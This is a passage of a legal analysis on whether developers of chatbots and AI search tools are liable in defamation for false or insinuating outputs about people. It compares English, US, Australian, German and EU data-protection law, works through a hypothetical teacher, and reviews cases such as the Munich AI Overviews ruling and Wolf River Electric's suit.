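But in all three cases another person had written the words. The claimant in *Metropolitan* could in principle sue the forum's posters, whereas nobody other than the developer and the deployer composed output B. Eady also said in *Bunt* that editors and publishers can be responsible for defamatory content they do not know about, because they have taken general responsibility for what appears. A developer decides how its model should answer questions about private people and trains it accordingly. That is closer to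 running a newspaper than to delivering letters, although a developer controls far more text than an editor does and reads a far smaller share of it.

The comparison with *Metropolitan* is stronger if a chatbot shows an exact extract from a web page and labels it as an extract. A judge might treat the extract like a search result and the model's commentary on it as the developer's own publication.

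### The English statutes

Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to someone who was not the "author, editor or publisher" of a statement, took reasonable care, and neither knew nor had reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. The Act defines the author as the "originator" of the statement, and the editor as someone with editorial or equivalent responsibility for its content or for the decision to publish it. It defines "publisher" more narrowly than the common law does, as a business that issues material to the public.

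The developer would probably be a publisher in the Act's sense because its business is issuing text to the public, even though it could say that it did not originate output B, since no human being did. Its best argument relies on the Act's list of activities that do not make a person an author, editor or publisher. These include providing a system by which a statement "is retrieved, copied, distributed or made available" electronically. That describes a search engine well but fits output B badly, because the exemption covers people involved only in such activities, and the sentence about T did not exist until the model generated it.

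Section 10 of the Defamation Act 2013 generally prevents a claimant from suing anyone other than the author, editor or publisher, in the same narrow sense of those terms, unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of them. Parliament wanted claimants to pursue the person who made the accusation rather than a bookshop that sold it. Even if a judge accepted that the developer was none of these, T could answer that there was nobody else to sue. He might have difficulty only where a deployer, such as the tutoring agency, was plainly a publisher and within the court's reach.

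Section 5 of the 2013 Act gives a website operator a defence if it shows that it "was not the operator who posted the statement". A claimant can defeat the defence if he cannot identify who posted the statement and the operator ignores a proper complaint. The section assumes a human contributor, but the user who asked about T posted a question, not output B. The developer might have a stronger case if the user published the conversation through a public link on the developer's website, since the user would then have chosen to post it.

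As of December 2026, no English or Irish court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's developer is the publisher of the chatbot's output. The nearest Irish dispute is Dave Fanning's claim over the photograph on MSN, which concerns an article supplied by another news site. That article is easier to describe as somebody else's content than an answer from Microsoft's own chatbot would be.

### Section 230

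American developers may have a defence that English ones lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most claims over what other people post. *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (Nagel-Bennett, 2024) gives the standard example: if a Google search for your name leads to a blog that libels you, you can sue the blogger but not Google.

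Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* lists three conditions for Section 230 immunity. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and another "information content provider" must have provided that information. A chatbot's developer should easily meet the first two, so the argument is about the third. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, reports that the statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that is partly responsible for developing a statement therefore loses immunity for it.

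The argument against Section 230 protection is that a model writes its own sentences. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2024) explains that models learn to imitate their training data but generally do not copy it. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely reported that Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the article, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. No website had made that accusation, so OpenAI could not shift responsibility to another provider. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing and arranging other people's content.

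Jess Miers, a lawyer who has worked on technology policy, argued the opposite in 2023. She compared chatbots to a search engine's autocomplete, because their output depends on what the user types and on text that other people wrote. Courts have accepted some automated processing of this sort. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Yelp's star rating for a business was still its users' content, although Yelp's software had combined their ratings into one figure. Miers's argument is more convincing for a chatbot that closely summarises a web page than for one that invents a crime.

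Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) warned that AI search tools might expose their providers to more liability than older search engines faced. The tort scholar John Goldberg, whom Volokh quotes in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, agrees that companies offering language models are substantially more vulnerable to libel claims than traditional platforms.

No American court appears to have ruled on Section 230 in a libel case about a chatbot. OpenAI did not rely on it in *Walters*, and Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's claim concerned damages, publication and actual malice. The companies may doubt the defence would work, or may not want to risk an unfavourable precedent when they can win on other grounds.

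The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors sued over fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms and alleged that Meta's AI tools had helped to create them. On 24 March 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Katten's *Kattison Avenue* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its tools had "literally generat[ed]" the images and text. On the same day the court accepted Meta's defence in *Suddeth v. Meta* because those plaintiffs had complained about algorithms that amplified the advertisements, not tools that wrote them, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The Bouck plaintiffs later lost because the court held that federal securities law overrode their claims.

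Congress could settle the question. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. Other senators have proposed repealing Section 230 altogether, but no such bill appears to have become law.

Even if Section 230 does not protect the developer, it may protect a user who shares the output. The statute covers users as well as providers, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. If the developer is the "information content provider" of output B, a parent who posts an unaltered screenshot of it is sharing information from another provider. In California, T might therefore be able to sue the developer but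 not the parent, even though the parent showed the accusation to the whole town.

### True facts from other people's pages

Output B could come from two accurate pages, a school newsletter that gives the date T left and a newspaper story that gives the date the investigation began. The developer wrote neither page. If Section 230 protects the developer when it displays the pages separately, the developer could argue that the law should also protect it when it displays the two facts together.

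*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) is the developer's best precedent. Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found an extract that placed it next to the words "indecency with a child". The extract came from a list of Texas court decisions in which an indecency case appeared beside his unrelated lawsuit, and Google's software had cut the text across both entries. Google kept the result up after he complained, but the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan held that Section 230 protected it because others had created the content and Google had made only minor automated changes.

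T would rely on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), which gave the western states the test that the court later used in *Bouck*. A service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes it unlawful. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski gave an example that suits T. A website can correct the spelling of a user's message and keep its protection, but it loses that protection if it removes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork", because the edit creates the libel. A model that reports the charge against T and leaves out his acquittal has made a similar change, though presumably not on purpose.

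The same reasoning applies to output B. The sentence is defamatory because it suggests a connection between T and the abuse, which neither page does. The model created that connection by choosing the two facts and joining them with "in the week that". In *O'Kroley*, by contrast, the two entries already appeared side by side in the source. Output B only rearranges existing material, but T's whole complaint is about the rearrangement. T's argument therefore seems stronger, although no court has tested it on generated text.

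Whether Section 230 applies would depend on how much of the accusation the source already contained:

| What the model does | Example | Strength of a Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a page exactly | "One parent wrote online: 'T abused pupils'" | Strong, because the parent supplied both the words and the accusation |
| Paraphrases an accusation on a page | "A parent has accused T of abusing pupils" | Uncertain, because the accusation is the parent's but the words are the model's |
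| Overstates what a page reports | "A court found that T abused pupils", where the page reports an unproven claim | Weak, because the added finding is what does the extra damage |
| Joins accurate facts from two pages | Output B | Weak, because neither page contains the accusation |
| Invents the accusation | Output A | Very weak, because nobody else provided it |

Grybniak's complaint that AI outputs presented the SEC's allegations as a court's finding belongs in the third row. The table also suggests that a developer seeking Section 230's protection would be safest if its chatbot repeated other people's accusations word for word, even though that would harm T more than a cautious paraphrase.

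### Machine-made associations in Australia and Germany

Courts elsewhere have already decided cases in which software linked a person to crime without stating an accusation. Milorad Trkulja, an innocent man, was shot in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004. People who searched Google for pictures of the city's criminal underworld saw his photograph among those of convicted criminals, and autocomplete suggested words such as "criminal" after his name. In *Trkulja v Google* (2018), the High Court of Australia held unanimously that his claim could go to trial. The court thought an ordinary user could take some of the results to mean he had links with the underworld, even though the pictures also included Marlon Brando. It also thought it strongly arguable that Google had published the results.

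In *Google v Defteros* (2022), by contrast, the High Court of Australia held by five votes to two that Google was not the publisher of a newspaper article its search results linked to. The 2004 article covered criminal charges, which prosecutors later dropped, against George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer who had represented underworld figures. A trial judge had awarded him A$40,000. The High Court reversed that decision because Google had only helped users find an article that the newspaper had written and published.

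Defteros sued over the linked article, while Trkulja sued over the associations that appeared on Google's own pages. Output B is much closer to Trkulja's results, because a user would not have to open either source page to understand the accusation. To rely on *Defteros*, the developer would have to show that it merely directed the user to the school newsletter and the newspaper story, neither of which accuses T.

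In 2013, the German Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man whose name Google's autocomplete had paired with "Scientology" and "fraud". It held that the suggestions were Google's own content, because Google's program created the combinations from data about users' searches. To avoid imposing too much liability, however, it made Google responsible only once Google knew of a possible violation. The suggestions contained almost no explicit statement about the man, so the case is a rare example of a top court holding a company responsible for an accusation that its software only implied.

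### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 a Munich publisher discovered what Google's AI Overviews said when a user searched for the name of its online shop with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It mentioned subscription traps, frequent name changes and unanswered letters, and falsely linked the publisher to two other companies. The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

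On 28 May the regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction, case 26 O 869/26, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough", but not the court's theory of liability.

Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information, and so had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) rejected this because the overview answered the question in its own words and arranged the material under its own headings, including advice on what customers should do. Some of its claims appeared in none of the linked pages, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The court also held that Google was responsible for the results because it had chosen to offer the AI and only it could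 influence its algorithms.

The judges also reasoned that, under Google's theory, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some work to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had not made the accusations, and Google would only have to act on obvious violations. T is in the same position as the publishers with output B, since neither the school nor the newspaper has done anything wrong.

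Google pointed out that users could check the overview by following the links. The judges answered that people are not normally excused for making a statement just because further research could disprove it, and that an overview would be of little use if people had to read every linked page. They also distinguished the 2013 autocomplete case, because the overview formulated an answer rather than suggesting a question.

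The court held Google liable as a direct *Störer*, a person whose own conduct causes an unlawful interference. A court can issue an injunction against a *Störer* without finding fault, but a claim for damages in Germany generally requires fault. The judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview might arise only after someone complains, because the publishers had already complained. The ruling therefore does not establish that Google is liable for every false overview from the moment it appears.

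The court did not give the overview the full protection of free speech. It accepted that a foreign company can rely on freedom of opinion, but considered that an opinion generated by an algorithm expresses nobody's conviction and is mainly part of Google's business. Google was responsible for the text as its own statement but received less protection than a person who had written it. A developer might fairly call that inconsistent. The court would presumably answer that a company can control a product without holding the views in its output.

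The judgment is provisional because it came from interim proceedings, in which judges rely on sworn statements and documents instead of a full trial. It does not bind other German courts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, notes that the court's reasoning could affect every AI answer service "if it holds". Google had the right to appeal, but there appears to be no appeal judgment as of December 2026.

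One of the claims the publishers lost directly concerns implication. They had asked the court to ban the accusation that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. One overview ended with a warning about a "known scam" that did this, but the judges held that neither overview had made the accusation against the publishers themselves. At most, readers might form that opinion after reading the text. Under German law, an implied claim is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that the text compels readers to infer. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, speakers would have to predict and reject every inference that somebody might draw.

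Output B would probably fail this test. A reader may well suspect T, but need not conclude from the sentence that he was involved in the abuse. A German court could therefore treat the sentence as the developer's own statement and still refuse T an injunction.

T might do better with the output that mentions his charge but not his acquittal. The German Federal Court of Justice treats a report as false if it deliberately withholds a fact that would have made the reader's conclusion less likely. For outputs produced before T complained, the developer could answer that nobody had deliberately left the acquittal out. That answer would be much weaker for outputs produced afterwards.

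## Proving harm and stopping the implication from recurring

Even if T persuades an English judge that output B accuses him and that the developer published it, he loses under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 unless he also proves that its publication has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to his reputation.

### What *Lachaux* requires

In 2014 British newspapers published articles about Bruno Lachaux, a French aerospace engineer who went through a bitter divorce in the United Arab Emirates. A judge held that the articles meant he had been violent towards his British wife and had falsely accused her of abducting their son. The newspapers argued that the articles had not done him serious harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, looking mainly at the words and their inherent tendency to damage a reputation.

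The Supreme Court also ruled for Lachaux, but for a different reason, according to the court's summary, *Lachaux (Respondent) v Independent Print Ltd and another (Appellants)* (2019). Lord Sumption held that serious harm is a question of fact, and that a judge must consider how the words affected the people who read them. If the words alone settled the matter, Parliament would have changed the law very little. He gave the example of a grave allegation that reaches only a few people, or people who do not believe it. Such facts used to reduce the damages, but since 2013 they have helped decide whether there is a claim.

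Lachaux could still rely on inference to prove serious harm. The trial judge had inferred it from the meaning of the articles, Lachaux's situation, the circumstances of publication and the inherent probabilities, and the Supreme Court saw no error in that. When a national newspaper accuses a man of beating his wife, some readers will know him or meet him later, and some will believe the accusation.

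T cannot draw such an inference from an answer that one user read, and even fifty readers may be too few. *Defamation in the digital age* (Milliner, 2025) describes *Tattersall v Tattersall*, in which the High Court struck out a woman's claim over a Facebook post that her daughter-in-law had shared with about fifty people during a family dispute.

But a single reader can be enough, depending on who she is. In *Dhir v Saddler* (2017), a slander case about a remark at a church meeting, Mr Justice Nicklin said that the identity of the recipients is likely to matter more than their number. T has a good case on harm if the only reader of output B is a head teacher who then withdraws a job offer, but almost no case if the only reader is a stranger in another city. Serious harm is also harder to infer because output B probably means only that there were grounds to investigate T, not that he was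 guilty.

### Adding outputs together

Suppose that 200 people ask a chatbot about T over three months. Ninety receive output B word for word. Sixty receive "T's departure coincided with the start of a police investigation into abuse", and fifty, all neighbours, receive the false address in Mill Lane. No single answer did serious harm, but 200 neighbours and parents now think a little worse of T.

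English judges have refused to add up the harm from separate publications in comparable situations. Mohamed Amersi, a businessman and Conservative donor, sued the former MP Charlotte Leslie and others over memos about him that had gone to individual readers. *Defamation*, a note on the case by the law firm Nelsons, says he could identify some of the readers but had no witness statements from them to show serious harm, and the court struck out that part of his claim. The television naturalist Chris Packham won £90,000 over accusations that he had defrauded donors to a tiger sanctuary, but the judge required cogent evidence of harm from each publication. Chambers' *High court provides rare guidance on the meaning of editor* (2023) notes that a claimant cannot meet the serious harm test just by citing a defendant's number of followers.

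A claimant cannot combine different accusations to reach the harm threshold. In *Sube v News Group Newspapers*, a couple sued over press coverage of their dispute with Luton Council. 5RB reports that Mr Justice Warby would not let them add together two or more less harmful imputations from the same publication.

The fifty answers about Mill Lane therefore cannot support a claim over the police investigation. The ninety identical answers are T's best evidence, because he can compare them to copies of one newspaper, and judges do consider a newspaper's combined readership. The comparison is even stronger for a search engine that shows one stored summary to everyone who types the same words.

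The sixty paraphrases are the difficult group. The developer would argue that each is a separate publication, like Amersi's memos. T would compare them to successive editions of a newspaper in which an editor has changed the wording but kept the accusation. T's comparison seems better, because on the developer's view a company would face less risk of liability the more its software varied the wording. No English court appears to have decided the point.

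The time limit for suing could lead the developer to contradict itself. Under section 8 of the 2013 Act, the one-year limit starts when a publisher first publishes a statement to the public, and does not restart for a later statement that is "substantially the same". To use this rule against a late claim, the developer would have to argue that its paraphrases are one statement, after arguing on the question of harm that they are separate publications.

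T would need the developer's logs to show how many people read each version of the answer. A useful record would include each answer's text and date, the user's country, the prompt and earlier turns, and any later answer that corrected the impression. A search for T's name would find most of the answers, but a person would have to read them to see which ones insinuate anything. Even a complete record would not show what the accusation did to T's reputation, so he would still want some users who read the answers to testify.

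If the developer has deleted the conversations, T could enter the same question many times and count how often the insinuation appears. If it appears in 30 of 100 attempts, and the developer admits that 400 people asked the question, he could estimate that 120 people read the insinuation. The developer would reply that the model has changed since those people asked. The estimate is also unreliable because small differences in a prompt can change the answer.

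### Presumed harm in American law

American law has no threshold of serious harm, but the Constitution limits when a jury may presume harm. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court held that a private claimant who proves no more than negligence can recover only for actual injury. This includes loss of standing in the community, humiliation and mental anguish, if there is evidence of them. Presumed and punitive damages require actual malice.

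The Court relaxed the limit for speech on purely private matters in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt. A teenager who worked for the agency had mistaken a bankruptcy filing by one of the contractor's former employees for the contractor's own. The contractor kept a verdict of $50,000 in presumed or compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without having to prove actual malice.

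The facts closely resemble a chatbot's mistake, because a commercial report sent to a handful of readers confused one party with another. A chatbot that wrongly tells five suppliers that a small builder cannot pay its debts might expose its developer to the same verdict. T is in a worse position because police investigations of abuse at a school are a matter of public concern. Under *Gertz* he would need evidence of injury, such as a parent who stopped lessons or a colleague who stopped speaking to him. For output C, many states would also require proof of financial loss. Where a court does presume harm, the claimant's own testimony can rebut the presumption, as Mark Walters's did when he testified that ChatGPT had not harmed him.

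### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has the best-documented loss in any AI libel case. In September 2024, its employees discovered that Google's answers named the company as a defendant in the state attorney general's litigation over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022 and solar lenders in 2024, but never Wolf River.

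Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, reproduces six versions of the accusation, which vary with the search. One dates the lawsuit to 2022, another dates it to March 2024, and two wrongly describe Wolf River as a lender. Google's autocomplete suggested some of the searches, including "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". A notice that generative AI was experimental appeared only to users who clicked "Show more".

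The complaint has a separate count for defamation by implication. Most of it repeats the express falsehoods, but two items are actually implications. One answer named Wolf River among the defendants and then reported that the attorney general had obtained judgments against installers and lenders, which had returned over $300,000 to consumers. The company says readers would conclude it was among those that had paid. Another answer advised anyone whom Wolf River had misled to consider complaining to the attorney general. The advice contains no false statement, but it suggests there is something to complain about. Wolf River says several customers did complain.

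The complaint lists four losses from March 2025:

| Customer | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First householder | Cancelled, mentioning lawsuits he had found on Google | $39,680 |
| Prospective customer | Refused a proposal after reading online about the attorney general's suit | $26,400 |
| Second householder | Cancelled even though the chief executive said the claims were false | $150,000 |
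| Non-profit organisation | Ended a solar project and a lighting project over "several lawsuits in the last year" | $174,044 |

The listed contracts add up to about $390,000. A letter Wolf River sent with the complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 the company estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The contracts date from 2025 and equal less than 2% of the claimed 2024 losses, so Wolf River must prove the rest another way, perhaps from its sales before and after the answers appeared. Google can argue that the solar market changed, that customers had other complaints, or that a contract's price is not its profit.

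The four losses are still much better evidence than other claimants have offered. They would probably do much to prove serious financial loss, as English law requires of a business, at least for the answers those customers saw. Eugene Volokh thinks the evidence of loss, together with Wolf River's apparent status as a private figure, makes its case considerably stronger than earlier ones.

The only ruling so far in the libel suit against Google concerned which court should hear it. Google moved the case from Minnesota state court to federal court on 9 June 2025. Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Google had thirty days to move the case once it could tell that more than $75,000 was at stake, and it missed that deadline because it had received a letter claiming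 $24.7 million in March 2025. There appears to be no judgment on the libel claim as of December 2026.

### Ashley MacIsaac's concert

In December 2025, a similar confusion led the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, to cancel a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after confronting him with a Google AI Overview. He later alleged that the overview had listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm, and had described him as being on the national sex offender registry. According to The Canadian Press' *Alleged defamation Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac files lawsuit against Google* (2026), MacIsaac said the claims came from articles about a man with the same last name.

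Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, arguing among other things that the overview had a defective design. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that he dropped the suit on 29 July with a notice of discontinuance that gave no reason. No court tested his allegations.

The First Nation publicly apologised to him, so its opinion of him recovered. His loss shows how much one reader can matter, because the organisation that read the overview was also paying for the concert. T would probably not have such evidence, because a parent who decides against hiring a tutor seldom tells him why.

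### Damages, injunctions and corrections

Damages compensate T for the harm readers have already done. He also wants the chatbot to stop, so he needs an injunction, a court order that forbids the developer to repeat the accusation.

In England a claimant who wins at trial can usually get an injunction if there is a risk of repetition. Getting one before trial is much harder, because since *Bonnard v Perryman* (1891) judges have normally refused to restrain a publisher who intends to prove the words true. American judges are warier still, because an order against future speech is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment strongly disfavours. Some now allow a narrow order after trial. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court accepted that a judge could forbid a woman to repeat statements about a bar once a trial had shown them to be defamatory. Wolf River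 has asked for an injunction and for a declaration that Google must remove the statements. In Germany the Munich publishers obtained their order within months. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal.

An order about output B is hard to word. If it forbids only the exact sentence, the model could still produce a paraphrase. If it forbids the developer to imply that T was involved in abuse, it covers paraphrases, but the developer cannot be sure in advance which sentences would put it in contempt of court. A workable order might forbid the service to mention the investigation in an answer about T, but an American court might refuse that order because it would also block a true statement.

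A correction is more likely to reach the right people with a chatbot than with a newspaper. An English court can order a losing defendant to publish a summary of the judgment, but a newspaper cannot find the people who read the original article. A developer that keeps logs could send the correction only to the accounts that received the defamatory output, without alerting anyone else to the implication.

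### Names, phrases and inferences

The simplest technical remedy is to block the person's name. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to produce certain names. These names included Brian Hood, the Australian mayor it had falsely described as a convicted briber, and the law professor Jonathan Turley. Another was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

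This kind of block stops implications as well as statements, because an answer that cannot name T is unlikely to suggest that he did something wrong. But it also removes all true information about him, so users could no longer learn from ChatGPT that Hood had reported the bribery. The block on Hood's name covered everyone else called Brian Hood, and a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used the chatbot to sort a class list. A block also misses answers that identify T without naming him, for example as "the only chemistry teacher at the school".

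Blocking a phrase is easier but less effective. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix" the answers about Wolf River, but PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the false claim about a lawsuit on 11 November 2025. James Keene likewise alleges that false answers about him continued after he complained. Those falsehoods were stated expressly, so a company can at least search for them by keyword. Output B contains no word that a filter could reasonably ban, since "police", "school" and "left" are harmless in nearly all other contexts.

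A filter for implications would have to judge what a reader will infer. A second model could do some of this by listing what an ordinary reader would conclude about each person in a draft answer, then checking whether any source supports those conclusions. Modern models could probably catch output B this way, but the filter would also block many harmless answers. Suppose that 1,000 in every million answers about people contain a false insinuation, and that the filter catches 90% of these but also stops 2% of the others. It would block 900 insinuations and nearly 20,000 harmless answers. It would still miss output C unless something in its input mentioned the hostel.

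Stopping the implication from recurring is much easier once T has complained, because the developer then knows the person, the accusation and the facts that suggest it. It can check answers about T for that one connection. Such a narrow check would stop paraphrases of the implication, would barely affect other users and could still allow an answer that explains the coincidence. The developer cannot apply it to copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

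### The Holmen complaint

European data protection law lets people challenge false outputs without suing for libel. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a Vienna-based privacy organisation, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model. By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called him a murderer. No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

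The complaint rests on the accuracy principle in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given the purpose for which it uses them. People can also demand that a company correct inaccurate data or complete incomplete data. A claimant need not show that anyone else read the output, that it lowered his reputation or that the harm was serious.

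When noyb complained earlier about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI said, according to noyb, that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person. Developers can also argue that a language model generates likely text and does not keep a record of anyone, so there is nothing to rectify. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view in 2024 that a model does not itself store personal data, though its outputs may contain them. A warning about possible errors will probably not excuse those outputs, because a task force of European data protection authorities concluded the same year that such warnings help but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

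How far the principle covers implied falsehoods depends on how the text creates the implication. Output C is the easiest to have corrected, even though it is the hardest to sue over in libel. A false address is inaccurate personal data no matter who reads it, so T does not have to find a neighbour who knew about the hostel.

An answer that mentions T's charge but omits his acquittal states nothing false, but T can argue that it is out of date or incomplete. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), a useful precedent for him, the EU's Court of Justice held that once a person asks a search engine to remove links about old criminal proceedings, the search engine must at least arrange the results so that the "overall picture" reflects the current legal position. The overall picture is close to what libel lawyers call the meaning of the whole text, and a reader is even less likely to find the acquittal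 from a single written summary than from a list of links.

Output B is the weakest case, because both dates are accurate and current. T would have to argue that the suggested connection is itself information about him. The Court of Justice partly supported this kind of argument in 2022, when it held that publishing the name of an official's spouse could amount to disclosing the official's sexual orientation, because readers could deduce it. But that ruling gave extra protection to a true fact that readers could infer, and did not make a company responsible for a false one. A regulator might prefer to treat output B as unfair processing, which the GDPR also forbids, rather than call two correct dates inaccurate.
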